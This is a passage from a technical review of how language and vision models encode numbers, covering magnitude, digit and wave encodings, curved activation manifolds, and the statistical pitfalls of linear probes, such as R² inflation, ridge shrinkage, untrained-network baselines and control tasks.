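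Including a jump at 10 improved the rank correlation modestly, by 0.02 to 0.09. The improvement from a jump at 100 was much larger, between 0.16 and 0.48 in the five instruction-tuned models for numbers from 70 to 130. An imaginary boundary at 150 added less than 0.05 in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. A smooth logarithmic encoding would produce almost no such effect at 100, so this is good evidence for a stepped component.

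Tokenization doesn't fully explain the steps, because Llama-3 reads both 9 and 10 as single tokens and still shows the jump between them. Temperatures show no jump where "cold" gives way to "hot", which suggests that the written form of the number matters more than a familiar category boundary. Over wide ranges, the steps are a smaller part of the geometry than the compression. In the earlier experiment with 26 magnitudes, the logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the variance in distance and the number of digits for 8–15%.

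### Digits and waves

Other researchers doubt that models mainly encode numbers on a single scale for magnitude. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from Llama 3 8B's arithmetic mistakes. When the model adds several numbers, its wrong answers are usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80% of them have just one wrong digit. Noise on a number line would instead produce answers slightly above or below the right one.

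Levy and Geva therefore probed each digit separately. For a digit t, the probe predicted the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so the ten digits were arranged around a circle. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases got no more than about 20% right. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one large circle found the exact number less than 1% of the time.

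These accuracies are not comparable with R². Suppose a linear probe predicts the numbers from 0 to 999 with an R² of 0.999 and normally distributed errors. Its typical error is about 9, so rounding gives the right integer only about 4% of the time. It would need an R² of about 0.999999 to be right 90% of the time. The failure of whole-number probes to recover exact values therefore does not show that the network lacks an accurate magnitude scale.

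The circular probes have the same weakness as linear ones. If the ten digits formed ten clusters in general position, a linear map could send them equally well to points on a circle, a straight line or a random scatter. The probe's accuracy therefore shows only that the digits are readable. Plots of the leading principal components are better evidence that the digits form circles, and Levy and Geva found circular patterns there too.

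Circles alone also cannot explain a near-perfect R² for the whole number. If each digit of a three-digit number sat on its own circle and the activations contained nothing else, a linear probe for the value would reach an R² of only 0.63. Adding components that repeat every 5 and every 2 units of each digit would raise this to 0.84. A higher score requires further frequencies or a separate magnitude component. Levy and Geva acknowledge that several encodings may coexist.

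Interventions give mixed evidence about which encoding the network uses. Levy and Geva edited Llama 3 8B's activations to move one digit halfway round its circle, which should add 5 to it. The model then produced exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, and a number close to it about half the time. An edit along a linear magnitude direction produced the exact target less than 1% of the time. Evidence for a linear encoding comes from Zhu and colleagues, who pushed Mistral-7B's activations along a magnitude probe's weights and increased the answer in up to 73% of cases. Their criterion was much looser, since they counted any larger answer as a success.

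Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the digit account. Mistral-7B processes numbers one digit at a time, and at each digit a probe can read the number formed so far, such as 567 at the third digit of 5678. When they replaced the activation at that digit with one taken from 9999, the answer to 5678 + 1234 rose by 20, as if only the 7 had become a 9. If the network used the number formed so far, the answer should have changed by thousands.

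*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) examines input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any processing, in models with a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. The probe compares an embedding with a mixture of sine and cosine waves evaluated at each integer, and picks the integer that matches best. In most of the models, it identified numbers it had not seen in training with near-perfect accuracy, much higher than that of linear and log-linear probes. Its accuracy on shuffled embeddings was zero.

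This result and the finding that models encode numbers linearly can both be right, although Kadlčík and colleagues take them to be contradictory. They tested exact recovery from input embeddings, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured approximate magnitude in later layers. A mixture of waves can also include very slow ones, which act much like a magnitude scale. The stronger evidence for waves is that the embeddings of most of the models trace wave-like paths in principal component plots and concentrate their variation in a few frequencies. In OLMo 2 32B, however, the pattern is weak and the wave probe does badly, even though the model gets fewer than 1% of additions and subtractions wrong.

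*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to every layer and to numbers in ordinary sentences. The wave probes identified most held-out numbers with over 90% accuracy, with exceptions mainly in the first and last layers. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, but those trained on sentences worked for both.

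Even a clear wave does not prove that there is a usable digit code. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly number embeddings repeat at each period. It found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system it examined, including word vectors that predate large language models. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

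They then trained several networks on the same data and used linear classifiers to predict a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10). The classifier scored 85 on a transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10.

A construction from Fu and colleagues shows how embeddings can have a strong wave at period 10 even when no linear classifier can separate numbers by their last digit. In it, a number's embedding moves a distance A for each unit of its last digit and a distance B for each complete ten. The strength of the wave depends only on A, but if B is large, numbers with the same last digit spread so widely that the ten groups interleave. The wave's strength reflects how far apart the group averages are, while linear separation also requires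 the groups to be narrow in the same directions, so neither measurement can substitute for the other.

These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because the same set of activations can contain a compressed magnitude scale, jumps where the number of digits changes, and repeating components for the digits. The evidence for each comes from different numbers, layers and measures, and a high R² for log magnitude is consistent with all three being present.

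### One probe for two notations

A probe can also score well by combining separate encodings. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. They trained ridge probes to predict the logarithm of each numeral. On Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both scientific and decimal notation reached an R² above 0.998 on held-out numerals in both notations.

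The probe recovers more than the number of digits. The numbers tested ran from two digits to nine, so length alone would give an R² of about 0.988 if the numbers were spread evenly within each length. An R² of 0.998 means that the probe also recovers more than 80% of the variation among numbers of the same length.

The model does not seem to convert ordinary decimals and scientific notation into one common magnitude. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on decimals and tested it on scientific notation, R² fell to 0.56. In the opposite direction, it fell to 0.34.

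A joint probe could hide separate encodings. Suppose that ordinary numerals of log magnitude y have the activation (y, 0), and numerals in scientific notation have (0, y). The two encodings are perpendicular, but the probe (1, 1) predicts y perfectly for both. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals would have the weights (1, 0). It would give every numeral in scientific notation the same prediction, so its R² on those numerals would be zero or less.

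The real scores lie between that extreme and full transfer. If the transferred probe's output had the right average but rose only a third as fast as the true value, R² would be 1 − (2/3)², or 0.56. Two encoding directions with limited overlap could produce that result.

A constant offset would explain the result just as well. With numbers spread over these lengths, the same error of one and a half orders of magnitude on every numeral would also lower R² from 1 to about 0.56. The two notations could then follow parallel lines, with the same encoding direction but different starting points. Reporting the correlation as well as R² would help, because an offset lowers R² but not the correlation.

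A third explanation, from Yuchi and colleagues, is that the single-notation probes are underdetermined. Many weight vectors fit one notation almost equally well, and the training data doesn't ensure that the vector that ridge regression picks will also fit the other. Noise cancellation could cause the same failure if a probe learned to subtract noise specific to one notation. In either case, the two notations might share an encoding direction that neither single-notation probe follows closely. The choice of layer may also matter, since the best probes for scientific notation came from near the top of the network.

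The failed transfer therefore suggests that the encodings are separate. A direct test would compare how the average activation changes with magnitude in each notation.

Yuchi and colleagues' probe did much worse on real text. On numerals from scientific papers, it had an R² of 0.51 and a median relative error of 19%, compared with 2.3% on the artificial questions. They suggest that numbers with different roles in a paper may occupy different subspaces, which one linear probe cannot combine well. They also describe Zhu and colleagues' result as evidence for a linear encoding in log space, which matches the method Zhu and colleagues used.

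### A character count on a curve in six dimensions

In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2026), Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues tested embeddings from several major providers. Linear models reconstructed the numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, but principal components explained less than 40% of the variance in the embeddings. Reconstruction got worse for numbers with more decimal places and for mixtures of positive and negative values.

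Davies and colleagues describe the remaining variation as noise, and their title denies that the embeddings are continuous. A low share of explained variance doesn't establish either claim. Digit components would add variance that isn't noise, and the helix is continuous despite its low reverse R².

The clearest example of a curved encoding with a high R² comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which measured the encoding's shape as well as the R². The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of individual letters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

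Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, almost exactly what it would score if the count were encoded along a half circle. The researchers warned that this R² does not mean the model represents the count along a single line.

They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. It took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance among these averages. If the encoding were straight, all 150 averages would lie on one line, and one component would capture all of that variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting, helix-like curve. In the next three, they twist in a more complicated way. The 95% figure doesn't show how much of the total activation variance the count explains.

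The representation manifold is thus one-dimensional, because the count alone fixes the position along it, but it bends through about six dimensions. A linear probe can reach an R² of 0.985 because the projection onto some direction in that space rises almost linearly with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features, each a direction that responds to a limited range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and widen as the count increases. Each feature resembles a broad step, but about two are active at most counts, and their changing mixture produces a nearly smooth curve. A reconstruction of the averages from these ten features matches them closely, with slight kinks, so the same encoding can look like a set of discrete detectors or a continuous curve, depending on the method.

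They explain the curvature as a compromise. Placing 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would require some activation vectors to be very long. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable and all the vectors similar in length.

Packing the curve into so few dimensions makes it ripple. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have vectors that point partly in opposite directions, and at still greater distances the vectors become more similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the ripples without a language model by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

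The model also uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains it, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break was due and barely changed elsewhere. Replacing an activation's component in the six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Some attention heads (components that compare information between tokens) rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a slight offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. This comparison would not work if the count lay on a single straight axis, because linear operations could only stretch or shift the count, and its product with the line width would keep growing instead of peaking. These heads use the curve's bends, which the linear probe leaves out, to detect the end of the line.

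## Dimension, sample size and regularization

The R² values calculated so far for helices, arcs and staircases assume unlimited data and activations that contain only the encoding. A real probe has thousands of weights, a limited number of examples and usually a ridge penalty. Each of these can change R² by far more than 0.014, the difference between a half circle and a straight line.

### Enough dimensions fit any labels

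A linear probe on activations with d entries has d weights and an intercept, or d + 1 parameters in total. Each training example gives one equation in these parameters, so with n examples and at least n − 1 dimensions, there are at least as many unknowns as equations. The probe can then fit any labels exactly, provided that no flat space of fewer than n − 1 dimensions contains all the training activations. With three points in two dimensions, this is like resting a flat board on three posts, which is possible whatever their heights if the posts don't stand in a row.

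When a linear probe has as many predictors as training examples, its training R² is 1 even if the labels are random. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of a target that is statistically independent of every predictor. The true R² is 0, but the regression fits its training data with no error.

Cacioli's probe had an R² of 1.0 at every layer because it was fitted to only 26 averages in 4,096 dimensions. It would have scored 1.0 on shuffled magnitudes too. Cacioli notes that such a score cannot help to choose a layer, and so checked the probe's direction in other ways, including the correlation between the first principal component and log magnitude.

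With more examples than dimensions, the fit is no longer exact, but the inflation remains. Subtract the mean from the n labels and treat them as one vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The predictions of a probe with p weights can reach only a p-dimensional subspace of it. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, their vector points in a random direction relative to that subspace, and on average the subspace captures a share p/(n − 1) of its squared length. That share is the training R²:

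expected training R² for an unrelated target = p / (n − 1)

With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples, the expected R² for an unrelated target is 0.82. An appendix to *ExplainIt!* (2019) gives the distribution of this R² for normally distributed labels. Its standard deviation here is only 0.008, so almost any unrelated target would give an R² between 0.80 and 0.84.

The usual correction is the adjusted R², 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), which averages zero for an unrelated target. *Minimum Sample Size Calculation for Multivariable Regression of Continuous Outcomes in Chemometrics* (2025) derives a sample-size rule from it. To keep the training R² within 0.05 of the adjusted value, a regression on 4,096 dimensions needs about 8,200 examples if the adjusted R² is 0.9, and about 52,000 if it is 0.36, the figure for Llama-2 on New York City.

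### Held-out scores can be too low

Probe studies mostly avoid this inflation by scoring the probe on held-out data. Excess weights lower R² there, because fitting chance patterns in the training set adds error on new examples. If the activations are roughly normal and the probe has no ridge penalty, its expected error on new examples is about n/(n − p) times that of the best possible linear readout. With 5,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 5.5. The unrelated target that scored 0.82 in training would score about −4.5 on new data. A quantity that the best readout predicts with an R² of 0.9 would score 0.98 in training and 0.45 on new data.

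In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Without a penalty, a probe fitted to 80% of the names had an R² of 0.95 on those names and 0.62 on the rest. With a strong ridge penalty, the two scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

The formulas above match the unpenalized scores almost exactly. If the best linear readout leaves 13.8% of the variance unexplained, the expected errors are 0.05 in training and 0.38 on held-out names, as Emneby and colleagues found. The same 13.8% gives the observed error of 0.067 for a probe fitted to all 8,000 names. Birth year therefore seems to be linearly readable from these activations with an R² of about 0.86, although neither probe came close to that on new names. A probe can score low on held-out names because it had too few examples, even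 when the information is present in the network.

### Counting how many values a readout can separate

*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) defines regression capacity, which measures how many values of a continuous variable a linear readout can distinguish per dimension. Each of P values has a set of activations that occur with it as other features of the input change. The capacity is the largest ratio of P to the number of dimensions N at which a single set of weights can read every activation in every set to within a tolerance ε of its value.

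If each value has a single activation, the points are uncorrelated and the tolerance is zero, the capacity is 1. This is the exact fit described above, apart from the intercept. Allowing some error raises the capacity, and variation among the activations for each value lowers it. If the activations for each value spread over a sphere in D dimensions, the weights must be perpendicular to all D directions to give every point on the sphere exactly the same reading. That reading must also match the value, so each value imposes D + 1 conditions and the capacity falls to 1/(D + 1). With nine directions of variation per value, a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can fit about 410 values exactly instead of 4,096. When the tolerance is above zero, the capacity also depends on the size of the sphere, and Slatton and colleagues find that larger spheres lower it.

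For real data, they project the activations onto random subspaces of decreasing dimension and find the smallest dimension in which suitable weights exist at least half the time. Capacity is P divided by this critical dimension. They applied the method to recordings from macaque monkeys looking at objects on varied backgrounds, with five ranges of size or position and 15 images in each. Capacity rose from the raw pixels to V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and again from V4 to the later inferior temporal cortex. Linear weights can fit any labels to 75 independent points in 75 dimensions, so such a result is informative to the extent that the critical dimension falls below 75.

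The critical dimension has a more concrete meaning than R² because it estimates how many neurons a downstream reader would need to recover the variable to a given accuracy. But like R², it doesn't measure how straight the encoding is. In the theoretical version, the labels are random numbers assigned to randomly placed points, so capacity can be high even when the points don't form a line and neighbouring values are far apart.

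### New sentences are not new values

Held-out data guards against memorization only if its values of the quantity don't appear in the training data. Suppose a researcher trained a probe on four of the five sentences in which Cacioli placed each number, and tested it on the fifth. Every test activation would be new, but the training data would already include four activations for the same number. Even if the network gave each number a random vector, with no order among them, the probe could still map each number's cluster of activations to the right value, for all 26 numbers, and reach an R² close to 1 on the fifth sentence.

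Holding out numbers instead of sentences prevents the probe from scoring well by memorizing each number's vector. A random vector for 70 doesn't indicate that 70 lies between 60 and 80, so R² on the held-out numbers would be zero or lower. A smooth encoding would pass whether it is straight or curved, so the test distinguishes an ordered encoding from a lookup table but doesn't show the encoding's shape.

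He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a version of this problem using questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?". They trained probes on Pythia-6.9B's activations to predict the order of the two numbers, and kept all questions about the same pair on one side of the train-test split. On an untrained copy of the network, the probes were right 86% to 89% of the time on three such tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Each test pair was new, but both of its numbers had appeared in other pairs. He and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a value for each number from its token, and conclude that their numeric results don't show that the model encodes the comparison. Shuffling the labels did not expose the problem. It also destroys any consistent value that the probe could attach to a number, so probes on shuffled labels stayed below 56%.

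### Random networks also make quantities readable

Even on held-out values, a probe can get a high R² from a layer with no learned encoding. Suppose each unit in a layer computes cos(w·x + b) from the input x, with its own random w and b. With enough units, weighted sums of their outputs can approximate almost any smooth function of x. A linear probe computes such a weighted sum, so if the quantity is a smooth function of the input, the probe can predict it accurately even for new inputs. Many other random nonlinear functions would also work.

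Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this result, which goes back to work by Rahimi and Recht in 2007. Suppose that averaging over all possible random features, each with a suitable weight, gives the target exactly. A network that draws only d of the features at random provides a sample from that average, and its error shrinks as any sampling error does:

average squared error ≤ K²R²/d

Here K is the largest value a feature can take, and R (unrelated to R²) measures how large the weights must be, which is larger for targets that change abruptly. Doubling the number of features halves the bound. The theorem proves that good weights exist, but not how many examples a researcher needs to find them.

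In the simulation with the flat sheet and the saddle, Kutluozen and colleagues also varied the width of the network. The untrained network's held-out R² rose with width and was close to 1 at about 100 features. From that width on, it was nearly the same as the R² of a network trained to report the two coordinates. The simulation somewhat favours the untrained network, because the input consisted of 256 random waves of the coordinates, which probably made the position linearly readable before the network processed them. The two networks differed on a harder test, in which the probe learned from points near the centre of the square and predicted points further out. At a width of 1,024, the untrained network scored 0.89 and the trained one 1.00.

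Real networks are normally a few hundred to a few thousand features wide. Kutluozen and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained copies of one such network, the vision model DINOv3 (768 features in the version they used), by probing for 12 coordinates of people and animals in drawn scenes. With the ridge penalty fixed at 1, the average R² was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. When they tuned the penalty separately for each network, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the apparent benefit of training at the fixed penalty came from the choice of penalty.

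They also fitted probes to the raw pixels of the same images, shrunk to 32 by 32. The table also includes three standard datasets of single-object images, where the targets include the object's position and size.

| Images | Raw pixels | Untrained DINOv3 | Pretrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
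| MPI3D | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On the drawn scenes, the probe's R² for position is 0.91 from the pretrained DINOv3 and higher from the pixels. It is also higher, at 0.95, from an untrained ResNet-50, an older type of vision network. The 0.91 is therefore not strong evidence that DINOv3 has learned to represent position, since position was already easier to read from its input. Only on MPI3D does the pretrained network score well above both comparisons. That lead shows that training made the factors easier to read, but not that it laid them out along straight lines.

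Probes also score well on untrained networks in other fields. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes predicted properties of 32,054 molecules from the internal activations of a network designed to generate drug candidates. The R² for drug-likeness was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without, and training raised the R² by no more than 0.036 for any property. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, but the probes didn't detect this improvement. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports an R² of 0.94 for the answer to an arithmetic problem in a trained transformer. The intermediate quantities needed to compute that answer were already substantially decodable before training.

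The baseline is sometimes lower. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), probes for properties of permutations averaged only 0.215 on untrained transformers, and probes on models trained on eight or more tasks scored higher. The baseline depends heavily on the target and the input, so a researcher has to measure it each time. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found that linear classifiers could recover properties of a number's digits from a random network, and recommends two baselines for such tasks, one from an untrained network and one from the input alone.

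### How the ridge penalty shrinks a reading

The penalty made such a difference to the untrained DINOv3 because its features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones. To see why that matters, rotate the activations onto their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. Ridge regression then handles each component separately. Let s² be the sum of the squared activations along one component, which is n times its variance. The ridge weight on that component equals the ordinary least-squares weight multiplied by

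s² / (s² + λ)

A component with s² far above the penalty λ keeps nearly all of its weight, and one with s² far below λ loses nearly all of it. The sum of the fractions kept, over all components, is the probe's effective degrees of freedom, which is in effect the number of weights it can adjust. If 100 of 4,096 components have an s² of 100λ and the rest have an s² of λ/100, the effective degrees of freedom are about 139. By the calculation in *ExplainIt!*, an unrelated target with 5,000 examples would then have an expected training R² of about 0.04, compared with 0.82 without the penalty.

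Ridge regression reduces overfitting in this way, but it also lowers the score of genuine information held in low-variance directions. Suppose that one coordinate of the activations equals the target exactly, with a variance of 1, that no other coordinate is correlated with it, and that there are 1,000 training examples. With λ = 100, s² is 1,000 and the shrinkage factor is 1000/1100, or 0.91. The probe's predictions cover 91% of the range they should, so

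R² = 1 − (1 − 0.91)² ≈ 0.99

Multiplying the coordinate by 0.1 reduces s² to 10, although the coordinate still determines the target exactly. The factor becomes 10/110, or 0.09, and R² drops to 1 − (1 − 0.09)² ≈ 0.17. The correlation between predictions and true values is 1 in both cases, because the penalty only shrinks the predictions. With the same penalty, collecting 100 times as many examples would bring R² back to 0.99, because s² grows with the size of the dataset.

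Here, reducing λ from 100 to 1 restores the original score. Tuning works less well when only some directions shrink, because the same penalty applies to every direction. A λ small enough to let the probe read a low-variance direction also lets it fit noise in every other direction with equal or greater variance. So if two quantities are encoded with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the one in the higher-variance direction will tend to get the higher score. A tuned R² depends on both how precisely the activations determine the quantity and how much variance its directions have.

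### The penalty also turns the probe

Because the shrinkage differs between components, it changes the direction of the weight vector as well as its length. Emneby and colleagues write the weight on a component as

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

With no penalty, dividing by the variance can give a low-variance component a very large weight. Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, of typical size σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. In the Llama-2 data, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

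When the penalty λ is very large, λ/n is much larger than the variances of the activations, and the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the quantity. The weights then point along the average encoding slope, which Haufe and colleagues call the pattern. As λ increases, a ridge probe therefore turns from the noise-cancelling filter towards the pattern, while its predictions shrink and its R² eventually falls to zero.

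The ridge penalty turns the probe direction, which affects whether that direction influences the network's behaviour. Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the start of a sentence about a person's birth and replaced the activation's component along the probe direction with another person's. They then measured the mean squared error between the decade the model predicted and the second person's birth decade. When they edited along the unpenalized probe's direction, the error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. Along the ridge direction it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained for such edits. They chose this penalty because it gave the best edits, so we can't infer how well a penalty tuned for accuracy would do.

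Held-out accuracy may well be the wrong basis for deciding whether to regularize a probe. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the unpenalized probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's. Yet editing activations along the unpenalized probe's direction had almost no effect on the output, while editing along the ridge probe's direction mostly had the intended effect.

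### Comparing layers and models

Researchers often plot R² layer by layer and conclude that a network builds a representation in the layers where the curve rises. Activations in a transformer's residual stream tend to grow with depth. If two layers contained the same noise-free information but the later activations were ten times larger, a fixed penalty could produce the scores of 0.17 and 0.99 from the example above. Someone reading the plot might then conclude that the network computes the quantity between those layers, although only the scale had changed.

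Tuning λ separately for each layer, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, removes this artefact, provided the range of candidate penalties is wide enough. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the true optimum may lie outside it. Barenholtz tried twenty values up to 1,000 for most datasets, but extended the range to 100,000 for transformer activations. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by one number, chosen so that every layer has the same total variance, has a similar effect to tuning. Rescaling each entry separately also changes which directions the penalty shrinks most.

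Even after tuning, scores are hard to compare between models of different sizes, because larger models usually have wider layers and the random-features result predicts higher scores from width alone. Kutluozen and colleagues probed three sizes of DINOv3 on the drawn scenes, with 384, 768 and 1,024 features. The pretrained networks scored 0.86, 0.91 and 0.91. The untrained ones scored 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74, a much larger increase with size.

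The same complication applies to the finding that R² for geographical coordinates rises with the size of a language model. An untrained language model has learned nothing about where places are, but its activations can preserve the spelling regularities that Garg used to predict coordinates. A wider model may preserve more of them. Comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same size would show how much of the increase comes from larger models having learned more geography.

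### Probes on fewer directions

Gurnee and Tegmark were concerned that probes with 4,096 to 8,192 weights could allow "substantial memorization", so they also trained probes on only the k largest principal components of the activations. This method keeps the first k components in full and discards the rest, whereas ridge shrinks components more as their variance falls. Choosing the components doesn't use the target, so it gives the probe no extra freedom to fit the training data, and the training R² expected by chance falls to k/(n − 1).

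Test R² rose with k, the number of principal components given to the probe, but the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as further evidence that the model explicitly represents space and time. They argue that the information must account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs more weights only to convert the model's coordinates into literal latitudes and dates.

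The first half of that argument correctly shows that part of the information lies in high-variance directions. But a curved or compressed encoding would also produce the gap. For example, a logarithmic encoding of the values from 1 to 1,000 has a perfect rank correlation with the value but an R² of only 0.77. If weaker components contain other curved functions of the value, adding them lets the probe combine the curves into a nearly straight readout, and R² rises towards 1. The conversion into literal coordinates could then be mostly the probe straightening a curve. A high R² that depends on hundreds of components is therefore weaker evidence for a straight encoding than the same R² from one or two.

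A network can encode a quantity even when a probe on the leading principal components scores poorly, because those components capture whatever varies most in the dataset. In Gurnee and Tegmark's work, the first several mainly separated types of entity. In the Llama-2 activations that Emneby and colleagues used, the variance along the first component was about 6,700 times the variance along the successful ridge direction, which gave that component little weight.

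A reduced-rank probe limits how many different weighted sums of the features its predictions can use. Shkolnikov (2026) predicted the average bend of each of five fingers from photographs of hands, using 1,024 features, so the ridge weights form a matrix with 1,024 rows and five columns. Reducing the matrix's rank to three forces all five predictions to be combinations of the same three weighted sums. With a single target, the matrix has only one column and already has rank one, so the method changes nothing.

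Shkolnikov tried ranks from three to eight, partly to keep the probe from memorizing. With five targets, the rank cannot exceed five, so settings of five or more impose no restriction. Rank three reduces the number of free weights from 5,120 to 3,078, which is still a lot for 6,400 training images. Unlike a principal-component probe, a rank-three probe also uses the targets to choose its three directions from anywhere in the 1,024 dimensions.

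Shkolnikov's main finding is that five vision networks reached nearly identical R² scores, between 0.547 and 0.559, even though they arranged the images quite differently. Two of the five had a similarity of only 0.41 on a standard index that runs from 0 to 1. Across 28 pairs from a larger set of networks, the index had no detectable relation to the difference in R². Shkolnikov attributes this partly to dimension, since projecting 1,024 features onto five targets allows many different projections that predict equally well.

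## Control tasks and selectivity for continuous targets

A probe with thousands of weights can learn almost any labels, so it may get a high score even if the network has not organized its activations by the target. Control tasks measure that ability by training the same probe on made-up labels. Language researchers designed these tasks for word categories, and the tasks work quite differently with dates, places and magnitudes.

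### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task has four steps:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with roughly the frequencies the tags have in real text.
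2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the random tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

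| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but far better at memorizing random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units achieved this with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

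A probe can only guess the random tag of a word that was missing from its training data. Its accuracy on the control task is therefore at most the share of test words that appeared in training, plus some correct guesses. This ceiling is high for ordinary text, where most words recur. In studies of places or historical figures, the test names are usually all new, so the ceiling falls to chance.

### Random values for new entities

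To adapt the method to regression, a researcher gives each entity a random value from the target's distribution, most simply by shuffling the true values among the entities. The researcher then refits the probe, retunes the ridge penalty and computes

selectivity = held-out R² for the real values − held-out R² for the random values

If the test entities are new, their random values are independent of the training data. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can be expected to beat a constant guess, so the control R² is zero at best. Selectivity then adds no information to the raw score. For example, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) used linear regression to predict the activations of answer tokens from those of other tokens in the prompt. R² was close to 1 for the correct answers and close to 0 for shuffled ones. The difference shows that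 the fit is not a statistical accident, but a high R² on new examples would show this without the control.

Selectivity can also be much higher than the raw R². In the earlier example of an unpenalized probe with 5,000 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, R² on new data was about −4.5 for an unrelated target and 0.45 for a readable quantity, so selectivity would be about 5 even though the probe explains less than half of the quantity's variance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) compares real and shuffled targets for unpenalized probes trained on 4,500 examples. If the activations varied in all 4,096 dimensions, the expected control R² would be about −10, and most of the gap between the two scores would come from the control probe overfitting.

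An early regression study ran into this problem. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, predicted the coordinates and populations of cities and countries, then repeated the fit on ten random permutations of the values. In place of selectivity they reported

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on real values) / (average error on permuted values)

If the error is the mean squared error and the control probe always predicts the mean, the error reduction equals R². If the control probe overfits, its error grows and the real probe appears better than it is. When Liétard and colleagues predicted the populations of countries with a linear probe, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models but also the highest error reduction (0.37), because its control error was unusually large.

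The control is more useful for classification, where blind guessing can score highly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained neural-network probes to predict the colour of an object, and counted a prediction as correct if the probe's top ten included the right answer. The probes scored 0.82 to 0.88 on new objects in six models, but the controls scored 0.88 to 0.99. A list of ten common colours will usually contain the right one. R² already corrects for this kind of guessing, since always predicting the mean scores zero.

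Shuffling still provides a significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which B is the number of shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real target) / (B + 1)

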